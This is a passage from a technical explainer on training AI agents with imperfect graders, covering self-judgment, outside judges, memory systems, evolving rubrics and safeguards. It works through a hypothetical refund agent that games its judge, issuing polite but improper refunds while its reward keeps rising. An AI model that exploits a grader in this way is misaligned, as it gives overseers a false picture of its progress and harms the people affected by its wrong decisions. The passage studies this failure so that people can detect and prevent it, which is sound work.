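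Suppose four attempts all fail and receive self-judged bonuses of +0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15. Test results alone would give no training signal. BSR compares each reward with the average of the other three, which produces advantages of +0.20, 0, 0 and −0.20. A single passing attempt among three failures without bonuses would get +1, so the self-judgment has a fifth of the effect of a real success. GRPO would remove most of this gap because it divides by the standard deviation. The best failed attempt would get +1.41, almost as much as the +1.73 for a real success.

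The gains are modest but consistent.

| Model and training length | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench-Live Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 steps | 31.0% → 33.2% | 7.1% → 8.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 steps | 32.1% → 34.7% | 6.3% → 8.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 steps | 34.4% → 35.5% | 7.7% → 8.6% |

Random bonuses of the same size left the 14B model at 30.9% on SWE-bench Verified, so the content of the judgments seems to matter. More training doesn't explain the gain either, because the model with BSR did better after 270 steps than the one without it after 400.

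The judgments were far from perfect. Wu and colleagues had another model, Kimi K2.5, repeat 200 comparisons every ten training steps. Agreement, measured by macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the two possible answers), was generally about 0.6 to 0.7 and declined somewhat as training went on. Guessing would give about 0.5. Fairly weak judgments may be enough here because the tests limit the damage bad judgments can do.

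StraTA also uses self-judgment as a correction. The agent first writes a short strategy, then carries out the task. Afterward, the same model flags steps that neither followed the strategy nor helped with the task, and each flagged step loses a fixed amount of reward. The model gets no reward for the review itself, so training doesn't directly teach it to flag fewer steps.

The size of the penalty affects the success rate, as the table shows for a version with a 3-billion-parameter model. The first row comes from an otherwise similar version without self-judgment.

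| Penalty for a flagged step | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 64.6% |
| 0.01 | 84.5% | 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 88.6% | 73.4% |
| 1.0 | 87.1% | 61.8% |

A successful run earns at most 1, so with a penalty of 1.0, a flagged step in a successful run can receive no more reward than an unflagged step in a failed run. On WebShop, this penalty performed worse than using no self-judgment.

Xue and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check the agent's flags in 200 runs before training and 200 after 50 training steps. Agreement rose from 72.6% to 90.1%. If GPT-5.5's judgments were correct, the published figures imply that the agent wrongly flagged about 30% of good steps before training and under 10% after. GPT-5.5 also checked for runs in which the agent only appeared to follow its strategy. It marked 1.5% of ALFWorld runs and 3% of WebShop runs as suspected cases but confirmed none. Because GPT-5.5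 is also a language model, the audit measures how often two models agree, not whether their judgments are correct.

Agreement with the outside judge rose in Xue and colleagues' experiment and fell somewhat in BSR. A self-grader changes whenever training changes the agent, so testing it once before deployment isn't enough. The shop could grade with a frozen copy of the original model instead, but that copy wouldn't improve with the agent.

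Both methods rely on labels because they start from a verified outcome, and in BSR the judge also sees the correct fix. A deployed refund agent has neither a verified outcome nor a correct fix, so these results don't show that it could learn from self-judgment alone.

### What an outside judge costs

An outside judge can be cheap. Grading 10,000 runs as long as those in Fan and colleagues' study would cost about nine dollars at the price of the decision model they used. Longer transcripts, larger models and judges that investigate with tools all cost more. Whether the delay matters depends on when the shop needs the grade. Ten seconds per run, as in Mohammadi's experiment, is no problem for overnight training but is noticeable if a customer has to wait for approval.

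Sending transcripts to another company raises a privacy problem that self-grading can avoid. Removing names and addresses helps, but if every identifying detail is gone, the judge can't check, for example, whether the agent verified the right customer. The shop can instead run the judge on its own hardware, though it may have to use a weaker model.

A hosted judge can also change while the agent is learning from it. If the provider updates the model, the same refund may receive a different reward. Even a locally run judge can change with a software update, as Mohammadi's did. So the shop should keep a fixed set of runs with known outcomes and have the judge grade them again after every change.

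An outside judge may be weaker than the agent, especially if the team wants a cheap one. A weaker judge can work when the questions are narrow, as in CM2's checklists. It is riskier when the judge has to solve the whole task to recognize a good result.

Two models from different companies can also share mistakes. In the phone-agent benchmark of Wang, Gu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B had 22 hard cases in common. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have shared only about four. Some of the overlap probably comes from runs that are hard for any judge. Whatever the cause, a second model gives less protection than it would if its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, and closely related models may give even less.

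A grounded evaluator also has drawbacks. Park and Choi note that someone has to build it for each service, connect it to the right data and keep it running. It can also rely too heavily on its metric. Their evaluator approved removing an email verification step because signups rose, while the stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts. The evaluator would also reject useful maintenance that doesn't affect signups.

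Programs that modify themselves needed outside evidence before language models existed. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules but depended heavily on its user to remove unproductive ones. For the late kettle refund, giving the grader the courier's record would probably help more than replacing the grader.

| What the grader sees | The agent's own model grades | Another model grades |
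|---|---|---|
| The agent's claim that the refund was allowed | Likely to accept the claim | Can judge only whether the claim is plausible |
| The transcript without the agent's reasoning | Can catch a chance misreading, but may be misled by the same page again | Can catch the error if it reads the page differently |
| The transcript and the courier's record | Can see that delivery was 34 days ago, without sending data to a second company | Has the same evidence, but the shop must share the data or host the judge |
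| The transcript and a verified outcome | Only has to compare runs with the same outcome | Has the same narrower job, at the cost of a second model |

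## What happens when an agent keeps learning from an imperfect reward?

All the graders described so far make mistakes. If the shop used their grades only to report how well the refund agent was doing, a wrong grade would slightly distort a statistic. But an agent that learns from its grades changes its behavior, so the grader soon has to judge runs unlike those it was tested on. Whether the agent improves then depends on which runs the grader gets wrong, as well as how many.

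### When the errors fall evenly

Suppose a judge accepts successful runs at the rate t and failed runs at the rate f, and every accepted run earns a reward of 1. An agent that succeeds with probability p then has the expected reward

R = t·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (t − f)·p

If t and f stay the same whatever the agent does, R is a linear function of p. As long as t is larger than f, the agent can raise its average reward only by succeeding more often. The judge's errors make this increase in reward smaller but don't reverse it. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a 10-point rise in the success rate raises the average reward by 7 points.

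With a weaker signal, the agent needs more runs to find out which of two similar ways of acting succeeds more often. The number of runs it needs is proportional to R(1 − R)/(t − f)². With this judge, the agent needs about twice as many runs as with true labels if it succeeds half the time, and about four and a half times as many if it succeeds in one run out of ten.

The same judge also produces very different collections of accepted runs, depending on how good the agent is.

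| Agent's success rate | Successes accepted, per 100 runs | Failures accepted, per 100 runs | Failures among accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 18 | 67% |
| 30% | 27 | 14 | 34% |
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| 90% | 81 | 2 | 2% |

At a success rate of 10%, two thirds of the rewarded runs are failures. GRPO can still learn from these rewards because it compares each one with the mean, which is 0.27 here. On average, successful runs score 0.63 above the mean and failed runs score 0.07 below it. A memory that stores accepted runs as examples does so without this comparison, so two thirds of its examples would be failures. A judge can therefore be good enough to train a weak agent's weights but too lenient to select examples for its memory.

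Hard tasks are a problem for GRPO too. If all four rollouts in a group fail, correct rewards would all be zero and the weights wouldn't change. But this judge accepts at least one of the four failures 59% of the time. When it accepts exactly one, that rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, as much as a real success would. If the judge's errors are random, these updates push in different directions and largely cancel over many groups.

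### When one kind of failure passes easily

Real judges make systematic errors. In the phone-agent benchmark, for example, judges built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B repeatedly accepted runs in which the agent had ignored a condition of the task or left the task unfinished.

Suppose that, for late refund requests at the kettle shop, the judge accepts 90% of correct escalations and rejects the rest because the customer is unhappy at the end. It also accepts 95% of improper refunds that come with a friendly reply, but only 10% of other failures, such as conversations the agent abandons halfway. An agent that always grants the refund with a friendly reply would then earn more reward than one that always escalates correctly.

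The judge's errors are hard to notice at first. Suppose the agent escalates correctly in 50% of its runs, politely issues an improper refund in 5% and fails in some other way in 45%. The judge grades 86% of these runs correctly, so a shop might well decide to use it. A simple model of training multiplies the share of each kind of run by e^(τ·r), where r is that kind's average reward and τ is the amount of training, and then rescales the shares to total 100%.

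| Amount of training τ | Correct escalations | Polite improper refunds | Other failures | Average reward | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.54 | 86% |
| 5 | 87% | 11% | 1% | 0.89 | 80% |
| 50 | 45% | 55% | 0% | 0.93 | 43% |
| 100 | 6% | 94% | 0% | 0.95 | 10% |

Training first removes the obvious failures, and true success rises from 50% to 87%. After that, the agent can learn only from the small difference between 0.90 and 0.95, which favors the improper refund. The average reward rises the whole time, so an operator who watches only the reward sees steady progress while the agent gets worse. The judge itself doesn't change, but its accuracy falls to 10% because the agent now produces mostly the one kind of run that the judge gets wrong.

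Researchers call this *reward over-optimization*. The standard reference is a 2023 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Wang, Gu and colleagues cite it for the finding that imperfect reward models predictably reduce performance. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model limits the damage. In the simple model, a penalty of weight β holds the agent at the mix for τ = 1/β, so a strong penalty has the same effect as stopping early. The penalty also limits what the agent can learn from correct rewards. More capable agents may attend to how they are scored, which would help them find gaps like this one.

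### Four rewards for one phone agent

Wang, Gu and colleagues tested how much the quality of a reward matters by training UI-TARS-7B, a small model that operates phones, in four separate runs on easy tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark. In one run, the reward came from the benchmark's rule-based checker, which inspects the state of the phone. In the other three, it came from the simple baseline judge, using a different language model each time. All other settings were identical, and the rule-based checker measured the results of all four runs.

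| Source of reward | Agreement with human labels | Success on easy tasks, best version | Success on all tasks, best version | Success on all tasks, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B judge | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

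The more accurate rewards produced better agents, both on the easy tasks and on the full set. The agent that learned from the rule-based checker had a large lead, partly because the same checker also tested it. That agent learned to do what the checker accepts, even where people disagree with the checker. Wang, Gu and colleagues therefore treat its result as an upper bound.

The two judges are equally accurate but tend to make different errors. The published figures imply that the GPT-5.2 judge accepted 4 of 127 failed runs and rejected 19 of 78 successful ones, while the Qwen judge accepted 18 of the failures and rejected 5 of the successes. If errors were random, the Qwen judge should be slightly better for training, because its t − f (the share of successes accepted minus the share of failures accepted) is 0.79, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.2. But the agent trained with the GPT-5.2 judge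 scored 2.7 points higher on the easy tasks than the one trained with the Qwen judge. This could happen if false acceptances cluster on particular kinds of failure and so teach the agent specific bad habits.

The evidence for this explanation is thin, though. The 2.7-point gap is between the best versions from each training run, and on the full set of tasks the two final versions tie at 25.9%. Wang, Gu and colleagues call the comparison suggestive rather than conclusive. Finding the best version requires true labels, which a deployed system doesn't have, so the tie is closer to what an operator would get. The reported computing time corresponds to a single training run for each reward, and the three random seeds apply only to the tests, so a second run could easily reverse the ranking of the two rewards.

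The results also show a faint sign of over-optimization. With the two less accurate judges, the agent's score peaked before the end of training and then fell by 2.0 and 0.5 points, while with the two more accurate rewards the final version was the best. But 2 points is only about 7 of the 348 test runs. Training also lasted only 300 steps, little more than one pass through 553 practice tasks, and an agent that learned at a refund desk for months would have far more time to find bad behavior that its judge accepts.

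### Where a wrong lesson stays

How long an error lasts depends on what the agent changed in response to it.

An operator can't remove a single wrong lesson from the weights, because the update that made improper refunds more likely also affected how the agent reads order pages and words its replies. The operator can restore an earlier copy of the weights, which discards everything useful the agent has learned since, or wait for later rewards to correct the behavior. Waiting works only if the agent still escalates some late requests, because GRPO can't reinforce an action the agent no longer takes.

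A faulty harness change is much easier to find and undo, because it is a few readable lines and the previous version is on file. But it affects every task until someone notices it. For example, a line of code that always uses the "last updated" date gets every late request wrong, whereas a model that sometimes confuses two dates still gets some of them right.

A lesson in memory is also readable, and it affects only the tasks for which the agent retrieves it. But one bad lesson can lead the system to store more. After the agent stores "use the last-updated date to check eligibility", it follows that advice on the next late request and issues another improper refund. If the judge accepts that run too, the system writes a second note that seems to confirm the first. Deleting the first note leaves the second in place. To find every note that stems from the first, the shop would need a record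 of which notes the agent had read before each run.

ReasoningBank, the memory system of Ouyang and colleagues, is exposed to this problem. It extracts up to three notes from each run and simply adds them to the memory. The model that acts also judges the runs. On the shopping tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, its verdicts were right only 72.7% of the time. Success on those tasks still rose from 39.0% without a memory to 49.7% with ReasoningBank.

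To see how much the judge's accuracy matters, Ouyang and colleagues replaced its verdicts with true labels and then flipped some of them at random. Success rates were similar when 70% to 90% of the labels were right, and highest when all were. They also tested labels that were right half the time, but they claim robustness only between 70% and 90%.

The result is encouraging, but random flips are the benign case. At 70% accuracy they give t = 0.7 and f = 0.3, so true successes still get the label "success" more than twice as often as failures do. A label also has less influence in ReasoningBank than in GRPO. It determines only whether the model looks for reasons why the run succeeded or for lessons from its failure. The model then reads the run itself, so it may write a sensible note even if the label is wrong. If the agent and the judge misread the same order page, the model that writes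 the notes will probably misread it too, and random flips don't reproduce such shared errors. The 49.7% with the real judge is better evidence that memory can tolerate realistic errors, although it comes from one pass through a fixed set of tasks.

Other memory designs handle failures less well. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) stores routines extracted from successful runs. When Ouyang and colleagues added failed runs, AWM's success rate on the shopping tasks fell from 44.4% to 42.2%. Synapse, which stores whole runs as examples, improved slightly, from 40.6% to 41.7%. ReasoningBank gained more, from 46.5% to 49.7%, because it turns a failure into a warning instead of a model to imitate. AWM's drop is only about four tasks, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a judge admits failures to a memory built for successes. Direct measurements of how one faulty note affects later runs would be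 more useful.

Even a memory with no false acceptances benefits from pruning. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, an agent stores its own successful runs and uses them as examples for later tasks. On ALFWorld, its success rate rose from 73% to 89% when it kept every success, and to 93% when the system also selected among whole databases and kept individual runs based on how useful they were as examples. A shop could catch some false acceptances in the same way, by dropping notes if the agent tends to do worse after using them. But it would need a trustworthy measure of performance. If the judge that accepted a note also measures performance, a note that leads to polite but improper refunds will look very useful.

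### Should the reward stay fixed or change with the agent?

Freezing the grader keeps scores comparable over time, which is why Reward Engine freezes its checks before each revision. But a frozen grader may become less useful as the agent changes, because it checks for mistakes the agent no longer makes and misses new ones.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, measured this effect with RuHarness, a system that rewrites an agent's harness over several rounds. It uses a rubric to diagnose what the agent is doing wrong, and updates that rubric as it goes:

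1. The agent works through a set of tasks. A language model describes each failure and turns recurring problems into criteria, such as whether the agent ran the scripts it wrote.
2. A judge that doesn't know the outcomes marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable in each run.
3. The system compares these marks with the true outcomes. It favors criteria that failed runs violate more often than successful ones, and that account for many of the current failures.
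4. The ten most useful criteria guide up to three revisions of the harness. The system adopts the best revision only if it scores more than five points higher than the current harness on a separate set of validation tasks.

Criteria become inactive when the failures they describe stop occurring, and can become active again if those failures return. In one series of office tasks, the rubric first covered whether the agent had run its scripts, then whether the output file existed under the right name, and later whether the agent checked that a file existed before reading it.

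The table gives average success rates over five kinds of work for an agent based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

| Version | Tasks used for revising the harness | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 54.6% | 44.2% |
| Revised without a rubric | 57.1% | 45.8% |
| Revised with a fixed rubric | 56.5% | 44.4% |
| Revised with an evolving rubric | 62.4% | 53.7% |

On unseen tasks, the evolving rubric led by about nine points, and almost nothing carried over with the fixed rubric. Chen and colleagues also found that on the office tasks, the fixed rubric explained a shrinking share of the agent's failures over the rounds, which supports their account of why that rubric fell behind.

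It is less clear whether a fixed rubric is worse than no rubric. The fixed rubric did better on information retrieval, software engineering and mathematics. Its average is lower because of office work (34.0%, compared with 44.0% without a rubric) and code (57.0%, against 65.1%). The unseen sets contain between 36 and 100 tasks each, and Chen and colleagues report repeated runs only for the complete methods, not for these reduced versions.

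RuHarness needs many labels. It used the true outcomes of 45 to 380 tasks to revise each kind of agent, plus 26 to 98 for validation. Its design still suggests a sensible approach for teams with fewer labels, which is to let the diagnosis change between rounds but keep the test for adopting a revision fixed.

An updated reward without such an anchor can drift along with the agent. Majority voting is an extreme case because every vote comes from the current model, so a wrong majority can grow until the correct answer disappears. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *TEMPO* when they ran TTRL on Qwen3-14B. The model became more consistent, but the range of problems it could solve shrank. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 42.3% to 53.1%, while the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct fell from 69.1% to 56.7%.

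TEMPO uses a second model, called a *critic*, in place of the vote. The critic reads a solution and estimates how likely it is to be correct. Training alternates between two steps:

- On questions with known answers, the current model writes new solutions, a program checks them, and the critic learns to predict the results.
- On unlabelled questions, the model writes solutions and the critic scores them. The critic's score for the finished solution is the reward, and each token's advantage is that score minus the critic's score for the solution up to that token.

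The labelled questions can stay the same from one round to the next, because the critic is updated on the current model's attempts at them, including any new kinds of mistake. In one experiment, a model trained with a frozen critic at first improved as quickly as one trained with an updated critic, but it leveled off after about 100 rounds while the other kept improving.

With TEMPO, OLMO3-7B rose from 33.0% to 51.1% on AIME 2024 and Qwen3-14B from 42.3% to 65.8%. Both models had trained on those same questions without the answers. On AIME 2026, which they hadn't trained on, they gained only 3.4 and 0.7 points. TTRL left both models below their starting points on AIME 2026, so TEMPO's updated critic seems to prevent damage more reliably than it improves general performance.

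These results also required many labels. Zhang, Kong and colleagues used DAPO-Math-17K, which has about 17,000 problems with answers, for mathematics, and 12,800 labelled questions for general reasoning. They also used both sets for ordinary training beforehand. They don't report how few labels would keep the critic accurate, and they leave agents to future work. A refund desk could copy the method on a small scale by having its current agent redo fifty old cases in a sandbox every week. If staff had recorded the correct decision for each case, a program could compare the agent's new decisions with those records and show where the judge had started to make mistakes. Fifty cases would be far too few to train a critic, but they might reveal a new kind of false acceptance.

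### Which safeguards hold up

**Held-out checks before an update.** Testing each new version on cases the agent didn't learn from, and keeping it only if it does better, can still leave the agent worse than it started. RuHarness runs this check with true outcomes. The version with a fixed rubric went through the same check, but still scored 6 points below the original agent on unseen office tasks and 8 points below it on unseen coding tasks.

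Chance is a likely reason. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting each of 50 test cases right, a revision that changes nothing will still beat the current version by more than five points about a quarter of the time. If the system picks the best of three such revisions, one will pass by that margin about half the time. With 200 cases, the chance that one of the three passes falls to about a fifth. Small test sets can catch very harmful revisions, but they let through many that do nothing or do slight harm.

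**The final measurement should come from a separate grader.** In the refund model above, the judge that supplies the reward would give the ruined agent an average score of 0.95. Wang, Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring all four of their phone agents with the rule-based checker. Chen and colleagues went further and kept a third set of tasks that the system never used to revise or select harnesses. A shop without labels could at least use a different judge for its monthly report. That helps only if the second judge doesn't also overrate polite refunds, so a check against the courier's records would be better. The shop also shouldn't use the second judge's scores to choose between versions of the agent, because the agent would then be adapting to that judge too.

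**Rollback** means undoing a program's changes to itself. Ren and colleagues trace the idea to the success-story algorithm of the 1990s, in which a learning system backtracks through its own modifications and undoes those that haven't led to a lasting acceleration in reward. But rollback needs a trigger, and in the refund model the reward never falls, so a system that monitored only the reward would never roll back. The model that trained on its own grades in *S³Gym* would have benefited from rollback, but only the game's hidden score showed that it had got worse. After a score like that, the next-best trigger is a change in behavior that can be detected without grades, such as a sudden rise in the share of late requests that end in a refund.

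**Abstaining on uncertain runs.** One way to abstain is to use two judges and discard the runs on which they disagree. If each judge has t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, their errors are unrelated, and the agent succeeds 10% of the time, this reduces the share of failures among accepted runs from 67% to 31%. It also discards about 31% of all runs. But if both judges tend to accept polite refunds, they will agree on nearly all of them and the rule will filter out very few. Relying on a single judge's stated confidence has the same limitation, since a judge can be confident and wrong, as Mohammadi's was about an invented promise. Abstaining therefore deals with random errors, which are the less dangerous kind, and the experiments described here don't test it on an agent that learns for a long time.

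**Occasional human labels.** People can catch errors that the judges share, and they don't need to grade everything. If a small sample of graded runs gives estimates of t and f, the shop can turn the judge's acceptance rate into an estimate of true success:

p = (acceptance rate − f)/(t − f)

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, an acceptance rate of 34% corresponds to a true success rate of 20%. Suppose the acceptance rate rises to 42% after a month of learning. According to the formula, true success has risen to 31%. But if the agent has meanwhile learned to fail in ways the judge accepts, raising f to 0.3, the same acceptance rate means true success is still 20%. The shop can't distinguish these cases using the judge's verdicts alone, so it needs fresh labels after the agent has changed.

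The labels should come from a random sample of recent runs that the judge accepted, because the harmful errors are among those runs. If one in fifty accepted runs contains a kind of improper refund that nobody has noticed, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one such run, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. Once staff find such a case, they can write a rule for it or add it to the judge's instructions, and then search the memory for notes from similar runs.
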